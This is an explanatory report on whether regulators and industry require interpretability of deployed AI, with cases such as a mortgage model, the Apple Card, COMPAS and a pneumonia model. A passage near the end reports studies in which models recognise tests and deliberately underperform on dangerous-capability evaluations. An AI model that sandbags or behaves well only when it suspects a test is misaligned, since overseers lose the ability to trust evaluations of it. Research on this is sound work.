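# Do industry and regulators demand interpretability of deployed AI systems?

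## What counts as interpretability, and what counts as demanding it

Interpretability is the extent to which a human can understand how a model's inner workings produce its output. Machine-learning models learn their rules from data instead of having a programmer write them, and many do calculations so complex that even their builders cannot explain them in ordinary terms. People in industry and government often say that companies cannot deploy, and regulators will not accept, a system whose decisions nobody can explain. This claim is hard to test because people who ask for an explanation want different things, and some of them carry on without one.

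The question matters to AI safety because researchers hope to use interpretability to detect dangerous tendencies in advanced systems, such as deception. Some of them expect demand from customers and regulators to help put that research into practice. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei wrote that his company, Anthropic, would try to use interpretability to gain a commercial advantage in industries that especially value explanations of decisions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* argues that interpretability research could lead to wider use of AI in high-stakes settings.

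### One refused loan

Suppose a bank turns down a mortgage application because a model puts the applicant's risk of default above the bank's limit. The loan officer sees only the score. The people who built the model can see more, but little that helps explain the score. Jung and Bracke (2019), of the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, describe a model of this kind, fitted to data on 6 million UK mortgages. In an ordinary linear model, the effect of a mortgage's interest rate on the predicted risk of default is a straight line, so anyone can read off the effect of another percentage point. When they plotted the same relationship for the machine-learning model, the dots went up and down without forming a clear line. They also couldn't say what the model would do at an interest rate outside the plotted data, such as 10%, because there was no line to extend.

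Several people may now want something from the bank.

- The applicant wants a reason, preferably one she can act on. If she learns that her existing debts sank the application, she can pay some of them off and try again, and she has no need to see the model.
- The bank's validator, who checks models independently of whoever built them, wants evidence that the model is sound: that it predicts defaults on loans it has not seen before, and that it still behaves sensibly if house prices fall. (Validation is one part of what banks call model risk management, the procedures by which they document, validate and monitor their models.)
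- The supervisor, meaning the public authority that oversees the bank, wants someone to hold responsible: a manager who approved the model, knew its limits and can answer for the refusals.
- The engineer wants the mechanism. If the model has begun to refuse too many people, she has to find out what inside it is going wrong, and the sort of reason that satisfies an applicant will not get her far.

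The roles overlap. A supervisor may also want to know how the model works, and Jung and Bracke expect some managers and regulators to ask. But an explanation made for one person often doesn't suit another. Davis, Lo and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Machine Learning Models of Consumer Credit Risk*, built models on a public dataset of home-equity credit lines and then tried to explain them to four audiences. For lenders, they worked out which inputs had pushed each prediction up or down. For regulators, they devised a stress test that puts the model through extreme scenarios. For applicants, they suggested changes that would win approval, and could do so for 99% of the people in their test data. For data scientists, they found one simple rule that accounts for 70% of the dataset. Each audience took separate work, and an applicant would have little use for the stress test. Davis and colleagues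 present the study as a proof of concept on limited data.

### Two words that people use in opposite ways

*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) offers a usable way to separate these requests. It is a policy analysis of opaque models from the Financial Stability Institute, the part of the Bank for International Settlements that works with financial supervisors. The paper defines explainability as the extent to which someone can explain to a human why a model produced its output, and interpretability as the extent to which a human can understand how the model's inner workings produced it. An interpretable model is also explainable, but the reverse does not hold, since a bank may be able to give sound reasons for a refusal without being able to follow the computation behind it. Both properties come in degrees, so a supervisor who asks whether a model is explainable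 may only get the answer "yes, to a certain extent".

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the two words nearly the other way round. In NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework the agency is revising, explainability covers "how" a system made a decision, while interpretability covers "why" it did and what the output means to the user. *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021) sets out the reasoning behind this usage with the example of a car's "check engine" light. The explanation is that the car's software detected irregularities in the fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic. A driver can have a good interpretation in this sense while knowing nothing about engines, so the term means something very different here from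 what the Institute means by it.

Other official definitions make matters worse. US regulators, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note, define explainability as how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs, and Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority defines it as the degree to which people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms. Both are close to what the Institute calls interpretability. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whom Broniatowski quotes, has a third usage: an interpretable model is one whose form its designers have constrained so that people can make use of it or recognise what they know of the subject in it, and an explainable one is a black box with a second model built to account for it. Witzel, Gonnet and Snider (2024), in *Explainable AI Policy*, found the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act using "interpretability" and "transparency" interchangeably. (They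 run a company with an explainability method of its own, so they have an interest in stricter wording, but the inconsistency is easy enough to see.)

A rule can call for explainability, or a survey can find that firms want interpretability, without anyone needing to see inside a model. Whether they need to depends on what would satisfy the request. From here on, this report uses both words as the Institute defines them.

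### Readable models and explanations made afterwards

Some models are inherently interpretable, meaning they need no separate explanation. A scorecard that adds and subtracts points is one example, and a short decision tree that checks a loan applicant's income and missed payments is another. With either one, a loan officer can trace how the application led to a refusal.

When nobody can read a model in this way, engineers use post hoc explanation, in which a separate method explains the output afterwards. Attribution methods, of which Shapley values are the best known, divide the output among the inputs, so that missed payments might account for 40% of a refusal and a short credit history for 20%. Engineers can also make many slight changes to the application, record how the score changes, and fit a small readable model to the results. A third approach is to find the smallest change that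 would have reversed the decision. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues give the example of telling an applicant that the bank would have approved her mortgage if her average debt had been 15% lower.

Such methods need to examine very little of the model, as the research behind Jung and Bracke's article shows. In *Machine learning explainability in finance*, Bracke, Datta and colleagues (2019) changed the inputs to their mortgage model and measured how much each one influenced its predictions. They write that the method looks at the model's inputs and outputs "but not its inner workings". This is explainability without interpretability, and it leaves open whether the explanation is faithful, meaning that it identifies what actually drove the output rather than just giving a plausible story. This question hardly arises with a short decision tree, because the tree itself is the explanation.

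An explanation can also be local, covering a single decision, or global, covering the model's behaviour as a whole. Jung and Bracke describe both for the mortgage model. For one borrower, the method might identify the high price of the house as a factor. By averaging thousands of such cases, they obtained the main drivers overall, of which the age of the mortgage was the largest. They also found that a simple model and the complex one relied, with few exceptions, on very similar factors. A bank manager deciding whether to replace the old model would want to know that, but the refused applicant would learn nothing from it about her own case. They found it hardest to explain how the model would treat new kinds of data, and concluded that any account of its workings will have to be approximate.

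### Stated, formal and effective demand

A stated demand is what people, firms or officials say they want when asked, or when they complain. For example, in November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that the Apple Card, a credit card issued by Goldman Sachs, had offered him a limit 20 times higher than his wife's. He also complained that a customer service agent could not explain the algorithm or the difference in limits.

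A formal demand is something a law, rule, guidance document or contract requires a firm to provide. For example, a US lender that refuses credit must give the applicant an adverse action notice stating the specific reasons for the refusal. Broniatowski quotes the requirement that lenders "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

A demand for interpretability is effective if someone refuses, changes, withdraws or declines to buy a system, or fines the firm that runs it, for lack of an explanation. For example, Hamburg's data protection commissioner (HmbBfDI) announced in *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025) a fine of €492,000 on a finance company whose automated system had turned down several credit card applicants with good credit standing. The company did not answer adequately when the applicants asked why. It has since put considerable effort into improving how it handles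 such requests, which the commissioner took into account in setting the fine.

Each of these kinds of demand can exist without the others. Asking for interpretability is easy, so people may ask for much more of it than customers would pay for or legislators would write into law. A formal demand may also be unenforceable. Witzel and colleagues point to the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which calls for "notice and explanation" but has no enforcement mechanism. And demand can affect what companies do even when no rule states it. Jung and Bracke report that some financial institutions have held back from machine learning in some contexts because the models are hard to explain.

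In the Apple Card affair, the entrepreneur's stated demand for an explanation had no formal demand behind it, because the law required the bank to explain refusals but not the size of a credit limit. According to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), Goldman Sachs was nevertheless able to identify for the Department the factors behind its decision on every person who had complained there, among them credit score, income, debts and missed payments. The Department mainly wanted to know whether the bank discriminated against women. Its analysts relied largely on a regression on the bank's data for nearly 400,000 New York applicants, and they found no violation of fair lending law. Such a regression compares applicants' outcomes and doesn't require anyone to interpret the model. The bank still dropped a rule that had made customers wait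 six months before appealing their credit terms, and the card's website now describes the data used to set those terms.

Even a fine for a missing explanation is weak evidence of demand for interpretability. Berlin's data protection authority fined a bank €300,000 in 2023 for refusing to give a customer comprehensible reasons for the automated rejection of his credit card application, according to *Data protection supervisor imposes 550,000 euros in fines* on the city's website. *German Federal Data Protection Authority imposes 300 000 euro fine against bank*, a summary by Moldova's National Centre for Personal Data Protection, describes an algorithm that applied criteria and rules the bank itself had defined. The bank could therefore presumably have given its reasons, but chose not to.

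### Things often mistaken for interpretability

Firms and officials often respond to calls for explanation with something else. The substitute may be useful, and may even be what the person asking needed, but a firm can supply every item below for a model that nobody can interpret. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose testing, monitoring and human oversight as ways to make up for insufficient explainability, which implies that these measures are not themselves forms of explanation.

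- Disclosure that AI is in use. The applicant learns that a machine had a part in the decision. Witzel and colleagues treat transparency of this sort as a matter of how openly an organisation reports on its use of AI, separate from any insight into a particular model.
- Documentation. A file on the mortgage model can record who built it, from what data, for what purpose and with what known weaknesses. That helps a supervisor who is looking for someone to hold responsible. It can be complete in all these respects and still leave the reader with no idea how the finished model weighs an applicant's debts.
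- Audit logs. A log shows that on a certain day the model received these figures and returned that score. This answers the question of "what happened", which NIST assigns to transparency and keeps apart from both "how" and "why".
- Testing. The validator can compare the model's predictions with the defaults that later occurred, and can do so for a model that is a complete black box to her. NIST lists "valid and reliable" as one characteristic of trustworthy AI and "explainable and interpretable" as another.
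- Human review. Someone with the power to overturn a refusal gives the applicant a second chance, though the reviewer may understand the model no better than she does. After the complaints on Twitter, Goldman Sachs looked again at the credit files of the entrepreneur's wife and of another woman, and within days raised their limits to match their husbands'. The new limit dealt with the grievance about money, but it was no account of how the model had arrived at the old one.

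## The view that explanation is a condition of deployment

People who hold this view require an explanation when a decision can seriously harm someone, and do not accept test results, documentation or a human reviewer as a substitute. They argue that nobody can contest or check a decision without knowing how it was reached, that good accuracy figures can conceal dangerous errors, and that careful firms avoid systems they do not understand. Some add that readable models are no less accurate than opaque ones, at least on tabular data. For some of these arguments, a list of reasons or an accurate record would be enough, without examining the inside of the model.

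### Contesting a decision

An applicant who doesn't know why a bank refused her can't show that the bank made a mistake, and a regulator may struggle to tell whether the bank broke the law. US senators wrote in their Roadmap for AI Policy that black boxes "may raise questions" about whether the companies behind them are obeying existing laws (quoted in the Hyperdimensional newsletter article *On AI "Black Boxes"*).

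A much-discussed example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that it takes more than 130 inputs. If 1% of them are typed in wrong, more than half of the forms will contain an error, which could keep a defendant in jail. The score also leaves out how serious the current charge is. Judges have to allow for that themselves, and Rudin suspects that many don't know it is left out.

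Most of this requires a record. A defendant who can see the answers on his form can spot the typing error, and a judge could learn from a one-line note what the score leaves out. COMPAS is in any case more secret than complicated. Rudin takes its documentation to suggest that it would count as an interpretable model if its owner published it.

People sometimes do need to see how software works. Rudin's statement for the US Senate, *Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, & Copyright*, describes a program that New York City's medical examiner used to analyse mixed DNA samples. A federal judge ordered the office to disclose the source code. Serious doubts about the program's accuracy then emerged, and it eventually went out of use. The judge later cited estimates that it could be wrong more than half the time on samples from four or more people.

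Unlawful discrimination is harder to sort out because the term covers different complaints. An investigator needs data on outcomes, as in the Apple Card case, to find out whether a lender refuses women more often than men with similar finances. She needs to know what a model computes to find out whether it uses race, and a wrong account of this can mislead her. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model that imitated COMPAS, found that this model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. Rudin objects that COMPAS may depend only on things that are correlated with race, such as age and criminal history. A list of inputs would show whether a model uses race directly, but not whether a combination of other inputs stands in for it.

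### Errors that accuracy figures hide

In the mid-1990s a US research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, tell what happened. The most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they scored 0.86 on a measure called AUC, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple method that adds up weighted inputs. (AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.)

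Another method in the study produced rules that people could read. According to one of them, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have sent home some of the people who most needed treatment.

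The researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned the asthma pattern. They knew several ways to fix that, such as retraining the networks without the asthmatics. They were more worried about what else the networks might have learned. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network might have learned to predict a lower risk for them. So the researchers used logistic regression. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could correct it by changing one weight.

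Ordinary testing would not have caught this error, because the patients in the test data had received the same care, and the asthmatics among them did die less often. A doctor could have found it without examining the network's internals, by entering the same patient with and without asthma and comparing the results, but only if she already suspected a problem with asthma. This argument therefore supports requiring some understanding of the model as a whole, because a local explanation of one patient's score, or a file of documentation, is unlikely to reveal an error that nobody already suspects.

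Caruana and colleagues later fitted a newer kind of readable model to the records of 14,199 of the patients. The model uses a separate curve for each input and adds the results. It showed the asthma pattern again, along with others that looked suspicious. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to protect patients, perhaps because such people get care sooner. An expert can delete or redraw one of these curves without changing the rest of the model.

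Some hidden errors can be found without a readable model. Rudin mentions a neural network for chest X-rays that was picking up the word "portable" in the images, which identifies the type of X-ray machine, not a medical finding. She thinks even a post hoc explanation would have revealed this. More broadly, Josh Batson, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, told Lawfare, a publication on law and security, that he would like to reason about what a system will do in a new situation. He finds it unsatisfying to "toss it in all the situations, see what happens", but conceded that people live with this all the time.

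### Staying away from what one does not understand

Amodei argues that opacity already keeps AI out of many financial and safety-critical uses, because nobody can fully set limits on a system's behaviour and a few mistakes could do great harm. He writes that in some cases opacity is "literally a legal blocker", as in mortgage assessment, where the law requires decisions to be explainable.

Amodei's two obstacles require different levels of explanation. To limit a system's worst errors, engineers would want to understand its mechanism, since they can't test every situation. The mortgage rule requires less, because a post hoc method can supply the reasons for an adverse action notice, provided it is faithful to the model. Rudin thinks such methods often aren't. Amodei doesn't name a lender that has held back because of the rule.

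The pneumonia project is better evidence. The researchers chose a less accurate model that they could read, and they said they did so to avoid harming patients, which makes this a case of effective demand. But they were preparing a clinical trial some thirty years ago, and a company with a product to sell might choose differently. A more recent example is 2HELPS2B, a points score that estimates the risk of seizures in critically ill patients. Rudin, whose laboratory developed it with neurologists, told the Senate that it was the only AI model in use for monitoring the brain in critical care. She also said that doctors could use it only because they understood it, an explanation in which she has an obvious stake.

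Amodei does not yet want governments to require that companies be able to interpret their models. He hopes for a test, similar to a brain scan, that could reveal a wide range of faults in an advanced model, and in 2025 he expected researchers to develop one within five to ten years. Until then, he writes, "it's not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do". For now, he wants the law to require only that companies disclose how they use interpretability to test models before release.

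### Whether readable models cost accuracy

Rudin calls it a myth that opaque models are necessarily more accurate. If she is right, a firm can't always defend them by saying that patients and borrowers gain from the extra accuracy. She compares COMPAS with a three-rule model, which predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences, and predicts no arrest for everyone else. The two models had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida.

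The three rules look like something a person might have jotted down, but they came from an algorithm that searches for the model with the lowest value of

(share of training cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only when that cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. Such searches are computationally hard, and older methods settle for whatever they can find quickly. For that reason Rudin thinks it unfair to judge readable models by the decision trees of 1984.

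In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) explains why simple models should do so well. Many of the outcomes people want to predict are partly random, so two people with identical records may behave differently after they leave prison. Complicated models tend to fit the accidents in their training data and then do worse on new cases, so modellers have reason to choose simpler ones. The randomness also leaves many different models about equally good (the statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect), and among so many, some are likely to be simple. The argument doesn't apply to images and language, where the right answer is usually certain and, as Rudin accepts, enormously complex networks dominate. She believes designers can make some image models readable too, for example by having a network identify a bird by comparing parts of the picture with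 parts of typical birds.

Other results partly support her. Caruana and colleagues' readable model reached an AUC of 0.857 on the pneumonia data, compared with 0.846 for random forests, which combine many decision trees. On a much larger set of hospital readmissions, its AUC was within 0.001 of the best opaque model's.

*XNNTab* (2025) reports less favorable results on seven tabular datasets. XGBoost, another method that combines many trees, beat both logistic regression and a single decision tree on all of them. On a scale where 1 is perfect, its lead over the better of the two was less than 0.05 on five datasets, about 0.10 on another and 0.19 on the last. A neural network designed to be readable did much better, coming within about 0.02 of XGBoost on six of the seven. The loss in performance therefore depends a good deal on which readable model is used, and finding a suitable one takes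 work. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets. When the task was to sort cases into categories, no method was consistently best, and the methods that aim for small models took significantly longer to train.

Even if Rudin is right that readable models lose no accuracy, that doesn't show that anyone wants them. If customers insisted on them, they should have taken over by now. Rudin reported in 2018 that the evidence had not slowed the justice system's move towards proprietary scores. She attributes this to money, since a company can charge for COMPAS but could hardly charge for three rules that anyone can memorise, and she sees policy as the only solution.

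Rudin has proposed banning black-box models from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. She proposed this ban to the Senate for decisions about bail, parole, home loans and much of healthcare. It differs from a duty to give reasons because it would require the model itself to be interpretable. A milder proposal of hers would make companies report how well interpretable methods do on the same task.

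### Whether demand will follow supply

Some writers on online AI alignment forums predict that demand for interpretability will grow once better tools are on the market. They compare AI with mammography. In 1987 the American College of Radiology began to offer voluntary accreditation for the quality of breast X-rays. Only half of the providers applied, and only half of those passed. Congress made accreditation compulsory in 1992. A disaster can also lead to a rule quickly if the remedy already exists. In 1982 seven people died after someone laced Tylenol, a painkiller, with cyanide, and within two months US regulators required tamper-evident packaging.

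The history of mammography accreditation shows how a voluntary standard can become law. But clinics were accredited for the quality of their images and did not have to explain how their machines produced them, so the case is at least as good a precedent for demanding results as for demanding explanations.

The better product doesn't exist yet either, at least for language models. *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* describes models of about 500 million parameters that should be easier to analyse but needed roughly 4% more training data to match ordinary models. According to the same post, highly reliable models for single tasks might earn enough to draw investment away from less reliable general systems, but researchers would first have to learn to interpret them thoroughly.

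In *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022), Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher now at Google DeepMind, collected 19 ways in which interpretability might reduce the risks of advanced AI. Two of them concern demand from industry and regulators. Companies might come to regard interpreting a system as part of due diligence before they deploy it, and regulators could write more effective rules if they or the companies had tools for auditing models. A small discussion group ranked due diligence twelfth and regulation eighteenth. Nanda warns readers not to take these off-the-cuff ratings seriously, but the participants evidently had other reasons for caring about interpretability.

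### What should happen if the view is right

If explanation is a condition of deployment, we would expect people to reject some systems that pass their tests and to give opacity as the reason. Banks and hospitals would choose readable models over opaque ones of equal accuracy, and would sometimes accept lower accuracy, as the pneumonia researchers did. Regulators would act against firms that could not explain their systems, even without any complaint about the results, and would not accept extensive documentation as a substitute for an explanation.

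The forecast also implies that as interpretability methods improve, firms should start using AI where opacity now keeps it out, and rules that now require only disclosure should begin to require interpretability. If opaque models spread through lending, medicine and the courts without the firms behind them losing customers or permission to operate, that would be strong evidence against the view.

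## The view that results and accountability are what is really asked for

People who hold this view think that patients and borrowers need a system that gives good results and an organisation that answers for it when the results are bad. They say that someone who demands an explanation usually wants one of these two things, and that a firm can provide both without understanding its model. Philosophers have made most of the case, and they mainly argue about what people ought to ask for, which may differ from what regulators and customers actually ask for.

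### Drugs that worked before anyone knew why

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London compared opaque models with medicines. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. When London wrote, they had used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism was still uncertain. They had good evidence that both drugs helped.

Explanations in medicine have a worse record. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because, in theory, removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed the theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and retinol to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because the participants taking the supplements had more cancer and more deaths than the control group.

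London accepts that engineers can explain why a bridge will stand, because they know the relevant physics well. He limits his argument to fields where nobody has such knowledge, and there he wants people to choose whichever method is most accurate. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless there is some assurance that patients gain enough in other ways to make up for the errors.

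London also disagrees with Caruana and colleagues about the pneumonia patients with asthma. He thinks the neural network was right about their risk under normal care, and would have misled a hospital only if someone had used it to decide which patients could go without that care. He wants hospitals to validate a model for one decision, much as regulators approve a drug for a specific condition, and then compare the model with standard care in a trial. He worries that people will be tempted to mistake associations for causes when a model is readable.

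This account of the mistake is fair, but the researchers found the mistake because they had readable rules. A trial in which doctors followed the network's advice might also have exposed it, but only by harming patients with asthma.

### Whether a test tells us about the next case

Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, argue that the comparison with drugs fails for deep learning, the kind of machine learning that uses many-layered neural networks. A crash test is informative about crashes that nobody has staged, because physics connects them. Newton's second law is

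F = m × a

where F is the force on the car, m its mass and a its acceleration. A car that protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h should therefore protect them at lower speeds, where the deceleration and the force are smaller. Drug trials rely on theory too. Researchers expect body weight to affect how a patient responds to a dose, so they make sure to test people of different weights. Nobody has a comparable theory of what a deep learning model will do.

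Their example is a talking toy that must refuse dangerous requests. Suppose every dangerous request in the regulator's test contains the word "help", and none of the safe ones does. A toy that has only learned to refuse requests containing "help" will pass, but it may still answer a child who asks for bomb-making instructions without using that word.

If testers draw cases at random from those a model will actually face, they can put a likely upper limit on its error rate without any causal theory. A model that fails more than once in 1,000 cases on average has less than a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 of them without a failure. Stanovsky and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that no benchmark, however large, can show how a model will behave in future. But the limit no longer applies once the cases change, for example because a hospital starts admitting different patients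 or users try to trick the system. London recommends testing on several datasets and checking accuracy again as conditions change, which makes unexpected failures less likely but can't rule them out.

The critics would forbid deep learning models to act on their own in high-risk uses, however well they score, and would require a human operator to oversee them and be accountable for the results. They don't ask regulators to demand interpretability, because they think nobody can currently supply it. So although they reject London's confidence in testing, they too ask for accountability.

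A human overseer does not guarantee good results either. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, grants for the sake of argument that only outcomes matter, but points out that they depend on what people do with a model's advice. In one experiment he cites, people trying to spot deceptive hotel reviews were right 53.9% of the time with advice from a model that was 86% accurate, and 55.5% of the time without help. When they disagreed with the model, they usually stuck to their own answer. In another experiment, professional recruiters did worse and put in less effort with a model that was 85% accurate than with one that was 75% accurate.

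Buijsman thinks good explanations would help people judge when to trust a model, but he acknowledges that the evidence for this is thin. The usual post hoc explanations have made little or no difference in experiments, though a few designed for a particular task helped.

He advises keeping opaque models away from the final decision. He describes a health insurer whose model approves claims that score highly and passes the rest to employees, who assess them without AI. A claimant the insurer turns down can then get reasons from the employee who decided, even if nobody can interpret the model.

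### Robbins's catch-22

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that the need for an explanation depends on the decision and not on who or what makes it. He expects his daughter to explain why she hit her brother, but not why she suddenly started dancing. In the same way, he sees no need for reasons from a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It was 93% accurate, against 73% for human operators, and if it misses a case the caller is no worse off than without it. (He does mention the worry that operators might stop trusting their own judgement when the program detects nothing.)

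Refusing someone a loan does call for an explanation, but Robbins argues that an explanation is useful only if someone can check that the reasons are acceptable. That person must already know that debts and income are proper considerations and that height and skin colour are not. In that case, he argues, programmers could write the proper considerations into an ordinary rule, and the bank would not need machine learning.

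The last step is weak. A bank may know that income, debts and missed payments all matter but not how much weight to give each or how they interact, which it hopes to learn from the data. A list of proper considerations also does not show that the model relied on them, or that it did not use them as a stand-in for race. A faithful explanation could help the bank check a model that nobody could have written by hand.

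Robbins also only partly supports the view that results are enough. He concludes, much as Rudin does, that nobody should use opaque machine learning for decisions that require an explanation, which would rule it out for lending altogether.

### Machines and human deciders

A loan officer may favour a well-dressed applicant without realising it and afterwards cite the applicant's finances as the reason. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that people are often wrong about their own motives and invent reasons later, yet expect much more of machines. They quote a UK House of Lords committee, which in 2018 thought it unacceptable to deploy AI that could substantially affect someone's life unless it could give "a full and satisfactory explanation". The committee wanted regulators to be able to insist on more transparent systems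 in areas such as law, medicine and finance, even if these were less accurate.

Zerilli and colleagues support a legal right to an explanation but object to the demand to see a model's "innards". We can explain why Mary stays at home on Saturday night by saying that she is saving up for a house, without describing what her neurons were doing. They think automated decisions should be explained in this everyday way, so they want explainability but do not require interpretability.

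But Mary may have made up her reason, and a post hoc explanation of a model may be just as unfaithful. If a bank tells an applicant that it refused her because of her debts, and she pays them off and is refused again, it doesn't help her to know that a human might also have given her a false reason.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts that machines may be as transparent as people but still wants to hold them to a higher standard. The hidden processes behind human decisions are stable and much the same in everyone, so we have a fair idea of what can go wrong. AI systems differ in their data, design and goals, and they change quickly. Hill fears that they will discriminate in new ways and that this discrimination will be hidden in new ways. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a double standard.

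People are also easier to hold to account than software. A manager can question a loan officer, retrain her or dismiss her, whereas Stanovsky and colleagues point out that punishment does not reform software. Still, a court can make the bank pay for a model's mistake, and the bank can dismiss the manager who approved the model. Preventing the same mistake from happening again is harder if nobody knows what caused it. However, an examiner can run thousands of applications through a model, changing one detail at a time, which would be impossible with a loan officer.

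### Whether interpretability solves the problems people have in mind

The philosopher Maya Krishnan argues in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that the word "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that the problems interpretability is supposed to solve have other solutions. Buijsman discusses her treatment of three of these problems.

Krishnan argues that a doctor can be justified in relying on an output she can't explain if the system is reliable enough. This may satisfy the doctor, but it is less useful to someone who wants to appeal a decision. A model that is right 95% of the time is still wrong about some people, and that figure doesn't help any of them show that their own result is wrong. Buijsman adds that a person may accept all the facts in their file and dispute only the reasoning, which they can't do without knowing what it was.

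Another concern is discrimination. Krishnan argues that investigators can detect it by comparing outcomes, and that engineers can correct it without interpreting the model. New York's regulator took much the same approach to the Apple Card. Comparing outcomes works well for groups that investigators think to compare, such as men and women. But if Hill is right about new forms of discrimination, some victims may belong to groups that nobody has thought to compare.

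Finally, Krishnan suggests that a doctor who disagrees with a model needs to know only which features the model used. Buijsman doubts that this is enough, because people in experiments did hardly any better when they saw how important each feature was. His objection also applies to many of the post hoc explanations that firms could offer today.

### Authorising a use instead of opening the model

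*The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) turns this line of thought into a proposal for deciding which AI systems people may use. The fallacy is to make evidence about a model's inner workings the decisive condition. A surgeon may operate without anyone having a theory of her cognition. She passes exams, practises under supervision, and can be sued or lose her licence.

They would authorise a particular use and not a model in general, because a model can do well at one task and badly at a similar one. In an experiment they cite, AI helped consultants with many tasks but made them 19 percentage points less likely to solve a complex managerial problem correctly. Depending on the use, the checks might be formal proofs, clinical trials or review by experts and institutions. Each use would have to meet six conditions:

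- It stays within a defined domain.
- Someone independent can check the outputs.
- The operator monitors the system for failures after release.
- A named party is responsible.
- The people affected can obtain reasons and appeal.
- Someone has the power to restrict or withdraw the system, with triggers set in advance.

For a use d, each condition gets a score v of 1 if the operator has met and documented it, and 0 otherwise. The overall score is the lowest of the six:

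VC(d) = min(v₁(d), …, v₆(d))

A single 0 is enough to block authorisation, so excellent test results can't make up for the lack of an appeal.

This is stricter than current practice. Konrad and colleagues rate existing arrangements in medicine, credit, employment, autonomous systems and criminal justice, and give each a "low" on at least one condition. In medicine the weak point is monitoring. They cite a review of 692 approved devices, which found that the documents for only 9% included a prospective study of performance after release.

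Evidence about a model's internal mechanisms still has a role alongside behavioural tests, independent review and the views of experts and affected people, and it can reveal failures that tests miss. But finding information inside a model does not guarantee that anyone can make the model act on it. Konrad and colleagues cite a clinical study that found a gap of 53 percentage points between how well researchers could detect information about hazards inside a model and how well the model's outputs reflected it.

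The proposal still requires explanations, because people can't appeal without reasons. It drops interpretability as a general condition, but Konrad and colleagues accept that looking inside a model is plausibly the most direct way to detect deceptive objectives, and that evidence from inside the model is necessary wherever nothing else is reliable.

That exception could turn out to be large. In a 2025 study, Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished tests from real use with an AUC of 0.83, against 0.92 for humans. Another study showed that models can deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities. If a system behaves well only when it recognises a test, more tests of the same kind won't expose it. Monitoring might, but perhaps only after the system has done harm. This is hardly a worry with a mortgage model, but the decision to authorise an advanced general-purpose system might depend on evidence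 about its internal mechanism.

### What the view predicts

If this view is correct, we should expect regulators to approve opaque systems for specific uses when trials or experience support them, as they have approved some medical devices and vehicles. They would not reject a system with good results, careful monitoring and a responsible owner just because nobody can interpret it. When something goes wrong, investigators would want outcome data, records and the name of the person in charge, and a firm with bad results could not defend itself by showing that its model is interpretable. Business customers would negotiate over performance, audits and liability, and would accept a brief statement of reasons if they asked for one at all.

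Demand for explanations should also be weaker where people can easily check results. A radiologist can often find out from a biopsy whether a model was right about a tumour. A judge who keeps a defendant in jail never learns whether the defendant would have committed a crime if released, so we should expect people to keep asking for reasons however long courts have used the system.

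## The view that complex models cannot be explained

Some computer scientists object that nobody can explain a complex model, so firms cannot give a true explanation even if the law or a customer requires one. If this is right, a bank that is required to explain its model must either stop using it or give an explanation that is plausible but untrue.

People may believe that complex models cannot be explained because the models are too large for a person to understand, because post hoc methods don't recover what a model does, because explanations contradict one another and are easy to manipulate, or because language models' explanations of their own behavior are false. Each claim needs its own evidence. Researchers have proved parts of the argument for certain methods and models, but other parts apply only to current tools.

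### Too large for a human mind

GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Reading them at one per second would take more than 5,500 years. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite work on cognitive load suggesting that people can understand only about seven rules at a time.

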